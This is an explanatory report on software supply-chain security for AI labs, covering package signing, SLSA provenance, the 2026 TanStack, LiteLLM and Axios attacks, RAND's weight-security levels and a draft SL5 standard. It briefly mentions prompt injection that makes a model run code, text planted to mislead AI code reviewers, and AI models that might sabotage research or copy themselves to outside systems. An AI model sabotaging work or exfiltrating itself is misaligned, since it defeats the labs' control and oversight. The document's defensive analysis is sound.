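Socket advertises a case study on Anthropic titled "Reduced Sprawl, Improved Hygiene, and Faster Decision-Making". It is reasonable evidence that Anthropic has used Socket's products. It is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's checks work, because it is a vendor's account meant to attract customers.

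No lab seems to have published figures that would allow a comparison, such as the share of its builds that use hashes or how long it takes to replace a vulnerable package. A lab could release these figures without naming the packages it uses, and customers would learn more from them than from a list of the tools it has bought.

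## What signed releases prove

Pinning and release delays control which versions a company installs, but they do not show where a package came from. The main ways for developers to prove that are signatures, provenance attestations and trusted publishing. These work well against a thief who uploads a package from their own computer with a stolen token, but much less well against an attacker who controls the project's release pipeline.

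### Signatures, attestations and trusted publishing

A developer or pipeline signs a package by using a secret key to compute a short code, called a signature, from the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe.

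Because signing keys can be stolen, many open-source projects use Sigstore, which avoids long-lived keys. According to *Verified Builds*, Sigstore ties each signature to a pipeline's identity through a short-lived certificate and records it in a public log. An intruder who takes over a project's accounts cannot delete entries from that log. This matters because investigators of LiteLLM's October attack had fewer logs to work with after records were deleted, as Markovic (2026) reported in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

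A provenance attestation is a signed statement identifying the source code and pipeline that produced a package. A customer can check whether these match the repository and pipeline they expect.

With trusted publishing, a project registers its release pipeline with the package registry. Each time the pipeline runs, it authenticates to the registry and receives a short-lived publishing token, so the project no longer needs a long-lived one. GitHub recommends trusted publishing to npm maintainers, according to Datadog Security Labs. The project also has to revoke its old tokens, because anyone who stole one could still publish with it.

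| Measure | Who checks it | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The customer | Someone with access to a particular key or identity signed this exact file | How they made the file |
| Provenance attestation | The customer | A particular pipeline built the file, starting from a particular repository | Whether hostile code was running in the pipeline |
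| Trusted publishing | The registry | The upload used the registered pipeline's identity | Whether the project's developers intended the release |

Signatures and attestations help only if somebody checks them, which pip does not do by default.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that rates how far customers can trust the record of a build:

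- **Build Level 0** offers no guarantees.
- **Build Level 1** requires provenance, which may be easy to forge.
- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance.
- **Build Level 3** also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of their reach.

GitLab aims for Level 3 by having its own servers write and sign the provenance after a build job ends. The job never receives the token needed for signing, according to *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*. GitHub's standard attestations reach only Level 2. Projects can use them to reach Level 3, as the blog Engineer in Tokyo discusses, but they have to use a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. Customers then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

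The first draft of the SLSA standard explained how to produce provenance but not how to check it. The project later called this a large gap, because provenance stops most of the relevant attacks only if someone compares it with what they expected. Version 1.0 added guidance on checking.

Unlike the similar-sounding SLSA levels, RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, rate how well a lab protects its model weights. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop. A lab could require SLSA Build Level 3 for all its software and still keep its weights where any employee could copy them.

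### Valid attestations on hostile TanStack packages

The 84 hostile TanStack releases of May 2026 all had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations" (Kurmi, 2026). In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, an analysis for StepSecurity, Kurmi called the malware the first documented npm worm to produce hostile packages with valid attestations.

The attestations were valid, but the claim about SLSA Level 3 was wrong. TanStack's *Postmortem* confirms that the attacker published through the project's own trusted publishing setup without stealing an npm token, but it mentions no SLSA level. SLSA's own analysis (2026) confirms that the attestations named the correct repository and workflow, but puts npm's provenance at only Level 2. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces gives no level either, because the level depends on how the build service works.

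SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their standard, but they argue convincingly that a build service meeting Level 3 would have blocked this route. An outsider's proposed change had left hostile code in a cache, a store of saved files that the release pipeline also used. When the pipeline later ran, the code took the pipeline's short-lived token and used it to publish the packages directly. Level 3 requires the service to prevent one build from contaminating another's cache and to keep the signing key away from the build.

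SLSA Level 3 would not have fixed the original mistake, an automated job that ran strangers' code with too much access. SLSA does not assess how a project configures such jobs, and a similar mistake could expose other credentials.

Customers could not have detected the hostile versions by checking that they came from the right pipeline. OpenAI was then introducing software to check where packages came from, but if it checked only their origin, it would probably have accepted the hostile versions.

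The hostile code broke the pipeline's tests, so both runs failed and skipped their normal publishing step. New packages still appeared on npm, which was a clear sign of trouble. SLSA suggests that an alert for this combination could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because the first public report came only about half an hour after the first upload, according to TanStack's timeline. An alert would have saved more time if it had also blocked the packages automatically. TanStack's developers acknowledge that they were lucky, since an attacker who had not broken the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

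TanStack may not be the only such case. According to getcommit.dev, a minor source, an attacker used a compromised GitHub account in June to make Red Hat's pipeline build and publish 32 malicious packages, which also had valid provenance.

### LiteLLM's official pipeline and a clean source tag

By October, LiteLLM was using trusted publishing and signing its Docker images, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Neither measure stopped the second attack, because the official pipeline built and signed the code from the attacker's lookalike repository.

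The attacker changed the pipeline's instructions rather than contaminating another build, so better isolation between builds would not have helped. The signature correctly identified the pipeline that produced the release, but LiteLLM no longer had sole control of that pipeline.

According to PyTorchKR, the tag for version 1.107.0 in LiteLLM's official repository did not contain the hostile code, so anyone who compared the published package with that source could have found the extra files. An attestation might also have exposed the lookalike repository, but only if the pipeline recorded where it had fetched the code. If the attestation named only the repository containing the release instructions, it would have looked normal.

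### Attacks that a check of origin could have caught

Provenance is more useful when an attacker bypasses the official pipeline, as happened with the poisoned Axios releases that reached OpenAI in March. According to the blog AutoDoc Security Notes, the attacker uploaded them by hand and they had no provenance, whereas genuine Axios releases came from a verified pipeline. A company could have avoided them by refusing new versions without the usual attestation, but it would have had to check before installation because the malware could run as soon as it arrived.

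Similarly, the first hostile version of Microsoft's agent framework in November matched no release in Microsoft's repository, so checking for a matching source tag could have caught it. This check is simple enough to run automatically on every new version. It will raise false alarms for projects that publish first and add the tag later, and an attacker with write access to the repository could evade it by creating a tag.

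The table compares two checks a customer might have made. The answers are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody seems to have tested the checks on these releases.

| Hostile release | How the attacker published | Did it come from the expected pipeline? | Does it match the official source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March | By hand, with a stolen token | No, so the check would have caught it | Probably not |
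| LiteLLM, March | With a stolen token | No, but LiteLLM probably had no attestations to compare | No |
| TanStack, May | From inside the official pipeline | Yes, so the check would have missed it | No |
| LiteLLM, October | Through the redirected official pipeline | Yes, so the check would have missed it | No |
| Microsoft, November | Unconfirmed, with signs of a direct upload | Probably not | No |

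Comparing the package with its source would probably have caught all five, but it takes much more work than checking an attestation. Packages often contain files that the build generates, so they differ from the source for innocent reasons too.

SLSA suggests relying on independent rebuilders, who build packages from the official source on their own machines. A customer who installed LiteLLM from a rebuilder in October would have received a version without the hostile code, if the rebuilder used the official tag. If a project's builds are reproducible, so that the same source always produces an identical file, the rebuilder can also compare its copy with the published one and report any difference.

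Rebuilding does not help if the attacker gets hostile code into the official source, because the rebuilt version will include it too. SLSA version 1.2 therefore added a "Source Track", which covers how a project manages its source code. It records, for example, whether the repository's protections were active and whether a change met the review rules. A customer could refuse releases that lack such a record. Most companies would struggle to make these checks for hundreds of dependencies, so SLSA also lets a trusted verifier make them once and publish a signed summary.

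### Signing models and datasets

Developers can sign model files much as they sign packages. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can detect a changed, missing or added file. The same method works for datasets. NVIDIA began signing the models in its public catalogue that year, but there seems to be no good count of how many other publishers sign theirs.

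Someone who downloads a public model can use its signature to detect whether an attacker altered the copy in transit. The signature does not make the model safe to load, because a signed pickle file can still run code and a stranger can sign a malicious model under their own name. The signature is useful only if the downloader knows whose signature to expect.

A lab would probably gain more by signing its own models internally. If the lab signs a model's files when a training job saves them, and the serving engine checks the signature before loading them, the lab can detect any change made in between. An attestation could also record which code, data and earlier saved model the job used. After an attack, this would help staff find the last version from before the tampering.

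The training job should not hold the signing key, because hostile code in the job could alter the weights and then sign them. SLSA Level 3 keeps the key away from a build for the same reason. Even with the key elsewhere, the lab would sign whatever weights the job produced, including sabotaged ones.

Dataset signatures have the same limit. They can show that nobody has changed the data since a supplier delivered it, but not that the data was sound when it arrived. Signatures also don't keep weights or data secret, because a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one.

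### Protecting the pipeline and its accounts

TanStack's developers note that trusted publishing does not review individual releases, so any code running in an authorised workflow can obtain a publishing token. Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) add that a compromised workflow can obtain tokens for every package tied to its repository, which helps explain how one intrusion at TanStack reached 42 packages.

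A project should therefore guard its pipeline as carefully as a publishing key. The publishing job should be separate from the jobs that install dependencies and run tests, and it should not reuse files saved by less trusted jobs. After the attack, TanStack turned off its caches and pinned the outside components of its pipeline to exact versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also planned to assign owners to the folders that hold its pipeline instructions and to scan every proposed change for unsafe settings.

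The accounts that can change those instructions need at least as much protection. GitHub advises npm maintainers to log in with WebAuthn, a standard that supports physical security keys, instead of one-time codes. WebAuthn makes passwords much harder to exploit, but it would not have stopped LiteLLM's October intruder, whose stolen token had already passed the login check. A project also needs short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and a rule that no single account can both turn off the release protections and publish.

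That rule is difficult to enforce on an organisation's owner, who can usually change the rules. An alert to people the owner doesn't control is a useful backup, especially since both TanStack and LiteLLM learned of their hostile releases from outsiders. An AI lab that allows only signed code on its research cluster faces the same problem, because an attacker who takes over the signing pipeline can get the cluster to accept hostile code.

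## What the proposed security levels ask of outside software

Labs can't take every precaution with every package, so they have to decide which attackers to keep out. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposes a way to do this, with five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. The report is mainly about preventing the theft of weights, but each level also includes rules for outside software.

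### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists, security professionals from industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers used these interviews and published evidence to list 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups that range from running hostile code to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

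The researchers then sorted attacks by their "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time, money and access behind them.

| Class | Rough scale of the operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making untargeted attacks |
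| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

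Each security level should stop most operations in the class with the same number. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

The classes describe operations, so one group can carry out operations in several classes. A skilled gang counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and as OC3 when it spends months targeting one company.

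The experts rated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed by each route, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and 5 meant more than 80%. RAND generally assigned the defence against a route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the results in further discussions with the experts.

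Even with a low score, the risk can be serious if there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Poisoned packages make repeated attempts easy, because one release can reach thousands of companies.

### The routes that involve outside software

RAND's supply chain group contains three routes. An attacker can compromise a product or service that the lab uses, outside code that the lab builds into its own software, or a supplier that holds the lab's information. RAND's example of the third is the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins. The attackers got in through one of Okta's suppliers and could then reach 366 Okta customers.

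Three more routes are specific to AI: accidental flaws in machine learning software, deliberate compromise of that software or its suppliers, and prompt injection that makes a model run code. RAND's examples include flaws in Ray and LangChain, and a December 2022 attack that replaced a dependency of PyTorch's preview version with a malicious package.

Old flaws in ordinary software matter too. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's developers had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date.

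The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks were, but much less about familiar digital attacks such as stolen passwords. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. They also disagreed more about what states could do than about what criminals could do. RAND's judgements about outside software are therefore based on less expert agreement than its advice on passwords or software updates.

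In the attacks of 2026, criminals poisoned popular packages and reached AI companies through them, but the attacks did not show that this is a practical way to steal weights.

### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 must also meet the requirements of SL1 to SL3. The table combines RAND's main rules for third-party code with its deadlines for installing updates.

| Level | Main rules for outside code | Deadline for updates |
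|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Review the reputation of important software and compare it with alternatives | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Have the security team review all new suppliers; follow US government guidelines for secure software development | 7 days on staff devices, 21 days on production systems |
| SL3 | Track all installed software; hold suppliers with access to sensitive material to the lab's own security standard; keep outside code near the weights to a minimum | 2 days on staff devices and 7 days on production systems for critical fixes |
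| SL4 | Allow only approved applications on devices with access; require SLSA Level 3 for all software and verify all its dependencies separately | As SL3 |
| SL5 | Build all software internally or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as one the national security community recommends | As SL3 |

The rules at SL1 and SL2 are about the supplier, so they offer little protection against a poisoned release. LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack were all popular, reputable projects that would probably have passed a reputation review before the attacks.

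SL3's supplier rule is much stricter, and open-source software may be unable to meet it. At this level, RAND expects the lab to employ at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its workforce if that is more, run background checks on all employees, and undergo regular test attacks by an elite outside team. Hardly any volunteer project could match that. A lab would probably have to review the project's code and treat it as its own, but RAND doesn't explain how the rule applies to volunteers.

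#### Outside code beside the weights

At SL3, even authorised researchers cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked.
- They can run any code they like on a secured machine that strictly limits how much data comes out.
- They can work on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

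The limit on outgoing data is probably the most useful of these against a hostile package, because it works even if nobody spots the malware. In one of RAND's examples, the machine can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 years. RAND recommends a large safety margin, since a compressed copy or only part of the weights might still be useful to a thief.

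Even this level would disrupt research. RAND warns that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three arrangements.

#### Where SL4 and SL5 become difficult

SL4 requires a thorough review of every application before it can run on a device with access. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. A lab would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or build its own.

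RAND allows exceptions for an "important business need". PyTorch would surely qualify at most labs, so a lab that is unwilling to refuse exceptions could approve nearly all its existing software this way and still claim to follow the rule.

RAND also points out that a package can meet SLSA Level 3 while relying on dependencies that do not, and that the standard does not prevent a supplier from deliberately adding malicious code.

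At SL5, a lab could use an outside package only if a source the lab trusted completely had supplied or recommended it. RAND does not say who would examine the thousands of packages that AI researchers use, and the national security community has no obvious reason to do so.

#### What the rules do not mention

None of the five levels calls for a minimum release age or for pinning packages with a lock file. The closest measure is at SL3, where the lab keeps a protected reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights and frequently compares the running software with it. This would detect an unauthorised change, but not a poisoned release that the lab had accepted into the reference copy.

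The update deadlines could even make things worse, because a lab that rushes to install new versions is more likely to install a poisoned one. A lab can reduce this risk and still meet the deadlines by waiting briefly before it installs new versions. With a one-day minimum release age, staff would still have a day to install a critical fix before SL3's deadline. A seven-day minimum would need an exception for security fixes.

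RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams and not as a complete standard, so a lab can add a release delay without departing from them. But a lab that used the lists as a checklist would leave out the delay, which is one of the easiest defences against recent attacks.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. A non-profit task force formed in March 2025 has been trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the group's first draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They acknowledge contributions from security chiefs and engineers at several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but those people and companies do not necessarily endorse the draft.

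The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and leaves many others for later versions.

#### An isolated network with weight enclaves

Everything under SL5 protection would run on a network not connected to the internet or any other outside network. The network could include several sites joined by encrypted links. All its equipment would be in shielded rooms modelled on those US intelligence agencies use for secret material.

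Within this network, "weight enclaves" would hold the protected models and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave would be in a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media.

A lab could not use this network to sell access to a protected model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a lab whose AI systems do much of its research, because they think such models will be worth more for internal work than as products. RAND's version of SL5 does allow customer access, but through specialised secure devices that did not exist when RAND described them.

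#### How a package would get in

The draft has no separate procedure for open-source packages. Its general rules imply a route with several checks, which a new Python library might follow like this:

1. Staff place the library in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated tools screen it for hostile content, including text meant to mislead an AI model that reviews code.
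3. If the tools flag something or cannot decide, the library stays in quarantine. People review either all quarantined material or a sample of it.
4. Once cleared, the library can enter the wider isolated network. Researchers and AI models can try out code there without a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few permissions.
5. To run in a weight enclave, the library needs further testing and the lab's cryptographic signature. The AI chips themselves check that code is signed before they run it.

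Nobody could write and run code interactively in an enclave, which is how many researchers normally work.

This arrangement would have protected a lab well against the poisoned releases of 2026. Checking a package would probably take longer than the few hours most of those releases stayed online, so the process would act as a minimum release age. Malware that got through could collect credentials but would have no internet connection to send them out.

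However, isolation can fail. RAND cites a study that found 17 malware families, all suspected to be the work of states, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication between classified networks and the outside happened about 300 times a year. Code meant to sabotage research might also work without an outside connection.

#### The supply chain rules

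Most of the draft's detailed supply chain rules concern hardware and data. A lab would keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and check critical components for tampering and counterfeiting. If the lab could not accept the risk of an outside component, it would build its own.

Suppliers would also have to pass the lab's security requirements on to their own suppliers by contract. This works for chips and cables, but a lab usually has no contract with the people who maintain open-source software, so for that software it would depend mainly on its own screening, testing and signing.

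RAND's SL5 rule is stricter, because it would admit only software from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers experiment with much more code, as long as it is kept away from the weights. Their approach seems more realistic, since a lab could keep using familiar tools for most of its work, but it depends on the enclaves and confined environments staying isolated.

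#### What the authors leave open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three major uncertainties. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also doubt that current tools can detect hostile content from a sophisticated attacker, and they ask whether any long-distance connection can be safe from the most capable states. If none is safe enough, training one model across several sites might become impractical, because the sites would have to exchange results on physical media.

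The uncertainty about detection matters most for outside software. The staging area is useful mainly if its tools can recognise an attack, which, according to the proposal, will probably take research breakthroughs.

The proposed security levels also leave some practical questions open, including the exact limits on outgoing data, whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, and how much assurance a lab gives by certifying its own buildings. Later versions are likely to deal more directly with AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems.

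### Where the 2026 attackers fall on the scale

TeamPCP's attacks on AI companies mostly fit OC2. The group spread malware to anyone who installed the packages, and RAND puts skilled groups in OC2 when their attacks are untargeted. TeamPCP's budget is unknown, but the charges against two young men do not suggest a large organisation.

The campaign as a whole probably belongs near the bottom of OC3, because it lasted for months, compromised a series of well-known projects and passed stolen access to extortion groups. The effort spent on any one victim, though, was closer to OC2.

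The group behind the Axios attack is harder to classify because researchers link it to North Korea. RAND cites claims that the country spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so a group with its backing could probably mount an OC4 operation. But the Axios attack itself looks more like OC2 or OC3, because it relied on one hijacked account and there is no public sign that the attackers were aiming at OpenAI.

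So no lab faced a determined OC4 attack in any of these cases. A mass attack can give a capable group its first foothold with very little effort. The danger could have grown if the Axios attackers had noticed that one of their infected machines belonged to OpenAI and assigned a larger team to it.

### Which measures would have stopped them

The table applies RAND's rules to the three best-documented cases involving AI companies. The answers are inferences from the published accounts, on the assumption that the company followed the rules strictly.

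| Case | Lowest level that would clearly have kept the package out | What might have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Axios | SL4, because the poisoned releases had no provenance | Little at any level, because the pipeline needed the certificate to sign apps |
| OpenAI, TanStack | SL4, but only by rejecting genuine TanStack releases too | SL3, which forbids devices from holding credentials they do not need |
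| Mercor, LiteLLM's March releases | SL4, but probably only by rejecting LiteLLM altogether | SL3, if the labs had required Mercor to match their own security |

SL4 would have blocked all three packages, but only by blocking legitimate ones too. According to SLSA's maintainers, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, so a lab that insisted on Level 3 would have had to refuse every npm package that relied on that provenance. A minimum release age of one day would have stopped the same attacks with far less disruption.

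RAND's rules are much stronger against malware that is already inside a lab. SL2 requires the lab to keep weights on servers and off laptops, so there would have been no weights for the malware to find on the two OpenAI employees' devices. At SL3, employees cannot read the weights directly, so a stolen employee login would not be enough to copy them.

A lab may need SL3 even if it worries only about OC2 criminals. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, but malware on an employee's laptop can use that employee's access, so its activity on the lab's systems looks much like an insider's. A cheap, untargeted attack can therefore cause problems that RAND's scale assigns to more capable attackers.

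One SL4 measure might also have helped LiteLLM against the separate attack of October 2026, when an intruder redirected its release pipeline. RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of changes to the code that controls access to weights, so that an attacker with several employees' accounts cannot push a change through overnight. A similar delay on LiteLLM's release settings would have given its staff time to notice the hijacking, although the attacker had an owner-level token and could have used it to remove an ordinary delay.

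### Sabotage and research secrets

RAND's 2024 scale deliberately leaves out attacks that do not help a thief get a model's weights, so a lab could reach SL4 and still train a model on poisoned data. Some of the scale's measures would also make sabotage harder, such as keeping reference copies of software and requiring two people to approve sensitive code. The SL5 draft explicitly aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

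RAND's first scale also leaves out most research secrets. To cover them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five "insight security levels" for RAND in 2026, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same classes of attacker. They identified 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods. The new levels supplement those for weights, and a lab can choose one level for its weights and another for its methods. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

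The first two insight levels are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, separate networks and supply chain checks. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab might need shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than restrictions that protect model weights, because methods are part of everyday conversations and documents.

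An agent framework on a researcher's laptop is usually several steps away from the weights, but it may be in the same folder as unpublished research code. A poisoned package in the framework could steal a valuable method without crossing any of the barriers around the weights. A lab that ranks its software only by distance from the weights will underestimate this risk.

However, better software security would not be enough to protect methods. The experts in the 2026 study considered human routes, such as careless conversations, to be highly feasible for every class of attacker.

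### Would a lab ever adopt the strictest levels?

RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, the most expensive measures are a poor investment. The measures that would most disrupt work and collaboration were the most controversial.

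A lab at SL5 would have to replace or thoroughly vet outside software that its competitors download for free, and repeat much of that work with each update. A company in close competition has strong commercial reasons to put this off.

Outside pressure could change those incentives. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 25 September 2026 on draft guidance for securing AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the guidance's expectations could become part of federal purchasing requirements and wider commercial practice.

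Isolation would also slow research, and new code for work on the weights would have to wait for testing and signatures. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delays by confining the strictest rules to the enclaves. They also suggest that a powerful model inside an enclave could write a high-level plan, and less capable models outside could carry out the experiments. This might work well for automated research but would help less with studies of a model's internal workings, which need direct access to the weights.

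#### Preparing early

The task force's main answer to these burdens is that labs can prepare the slowest parts in advance and wait to switch to SL5 until their models are dangerous enough to justify it. The draft sets a target of six months from the decision to full operation, while *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six.

This is a sensible plan for buildings and chips, which take years to build or design. It is cheaper than working under SL5 rules from the start, and much safer than beginning construction after a crisis. But a lab has to spend a lot of money before it knows whether it will need the result. It also has to recognise when to switch at least six months ahead, which could be difficult if its models improve suddenly. The switch would not protect any weights that had already been stolen.

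Software also needs early preparation, because a lab that relies on hundreds of unreviewed packages could hardly replace or vet them all in six months while moving its research to an isolated network. The draft requires approved and signed code in the enclaves but gives no schedule for reducing the number of packages that need approval. A lab could start now by listing the outside code that runs beside its weights, removing what it does not use, and testing whether its training jobs work without an internet connection. These steps cost little compared with a shielded building, and they would make a poisoned package less dangerous even if the lab never adopted SL5.

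## What AI companies have promised and what laws require

RAND's security levels are not binding. An AI company's duties come from its own safety framework, which it can rewrite, and from a few recent laws, which mostly let the company decide how much security is enough. Both contain little about outside software.

### The labs' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out how each company handles the most severe risks from its models, including the theft of weights. OpenAI has two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is voluntary, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties.

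| Company | Attackers it plans for | Use of RAND's levels | Outside software | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies and most employees | Recommends SL4 to the whole industry for some future models | Central control of third-party applications and updates | Governments that target the company; sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Adopts the goals of SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | No specific rule | The strongest state groups, until a model can automate AI research |
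| OpenAI | Insiders; names no class of outside attacker | None in its governance framework | No specific rule in its governance framework | None named |

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind follows RAND most closely. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. It recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and Level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

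Level 2+, introduced in April 2026, builds on RAND's SL2. It adds background checks, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and other measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the higher standard but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement and has little outside accountability.

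Google DeepMind adopts the goals of each RAND security level but not the concrete measures RAND lists under it, which include rules on outside code. A model could therefore have "Level 3" security in Google's sense even if the company had done nothing to reduce the number of outside packages near the model's weights.

The company can also accept a lower level of security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer followed this rule, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

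Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at hacking. It still recommends only Level 2+ for such models, because it expects defenders to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. Relying on defenders to adapt is risky for software that companies are slow to update. A thief could use the stolen model to look for flaws in agent frameworks and serving engines long before every company had installed the fixes.

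#### Anthropic

Anthropic's promises have become weaker in some ways and more open in others. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

In May 2025, the month it introduced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers those protections had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that stage was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft of the model.

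In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change by separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this level of security alone.

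The company's reason is that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace. It promises to delay its own work if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it does not.

The argument about competition is reasonable, but acting on it removes the old policy's main attraction, which was that the company would stop even if nobody else did. Anthropic postponed training a model in November 2026, so it may still pause voluntarily, but outsiders have less of a commitment to hold it to if it doesn't.

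In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of dated security goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The broadest goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline, and it recommends SL4 once they can.

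The policy refers to outside software most clearly when it recommends central controls on third-party applications and updates to prevent opportunistic theft of weights. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself. Such controls could include a minimum release age, but the policy does not specify one.

#### OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The second rule matters more for protecting weights, because a thief can steal a model the company never releases.

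OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post. The lack of specified safeguards became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

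OpenAI's governance framework is more concrete about security. It lists encryption and approval by several people for unreleased weights, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, screening of employees and contractors, and restricted outgoing connections. It does not mention suppliers or dependencies, which is surprising because it was published around the time of the company's two package incidents. However, the list is not meant to be complete, and OpenAI had started to introduce release-age rules by then.

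#### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI said less in their 2025 frameworks, the versions METR lists in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition lets Meta put cost ahead of security. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state. This claim is clear, but outsiders have no way to test it. Either company may have changed its terms since.

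### What outsiders can check

Most outside assessments of the labs' security rely on documents, because few assessors get access to the systems. For example, the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* compares the wording of Anthropic's earlier policy with what is publicly known about its cloud providers. It concludes that a team at Google or Amazon could probably get the model weights if their company's executives approved. It also argues that Anthropic's deal to run Claude in Microsoft's data centres made the breach of its commitments worse.

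The post makes a plausible case about the wording, and its author did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. But neither the post, Anthropic's policy, nor the cloud providers' marketing can show which controls the providers have in place.

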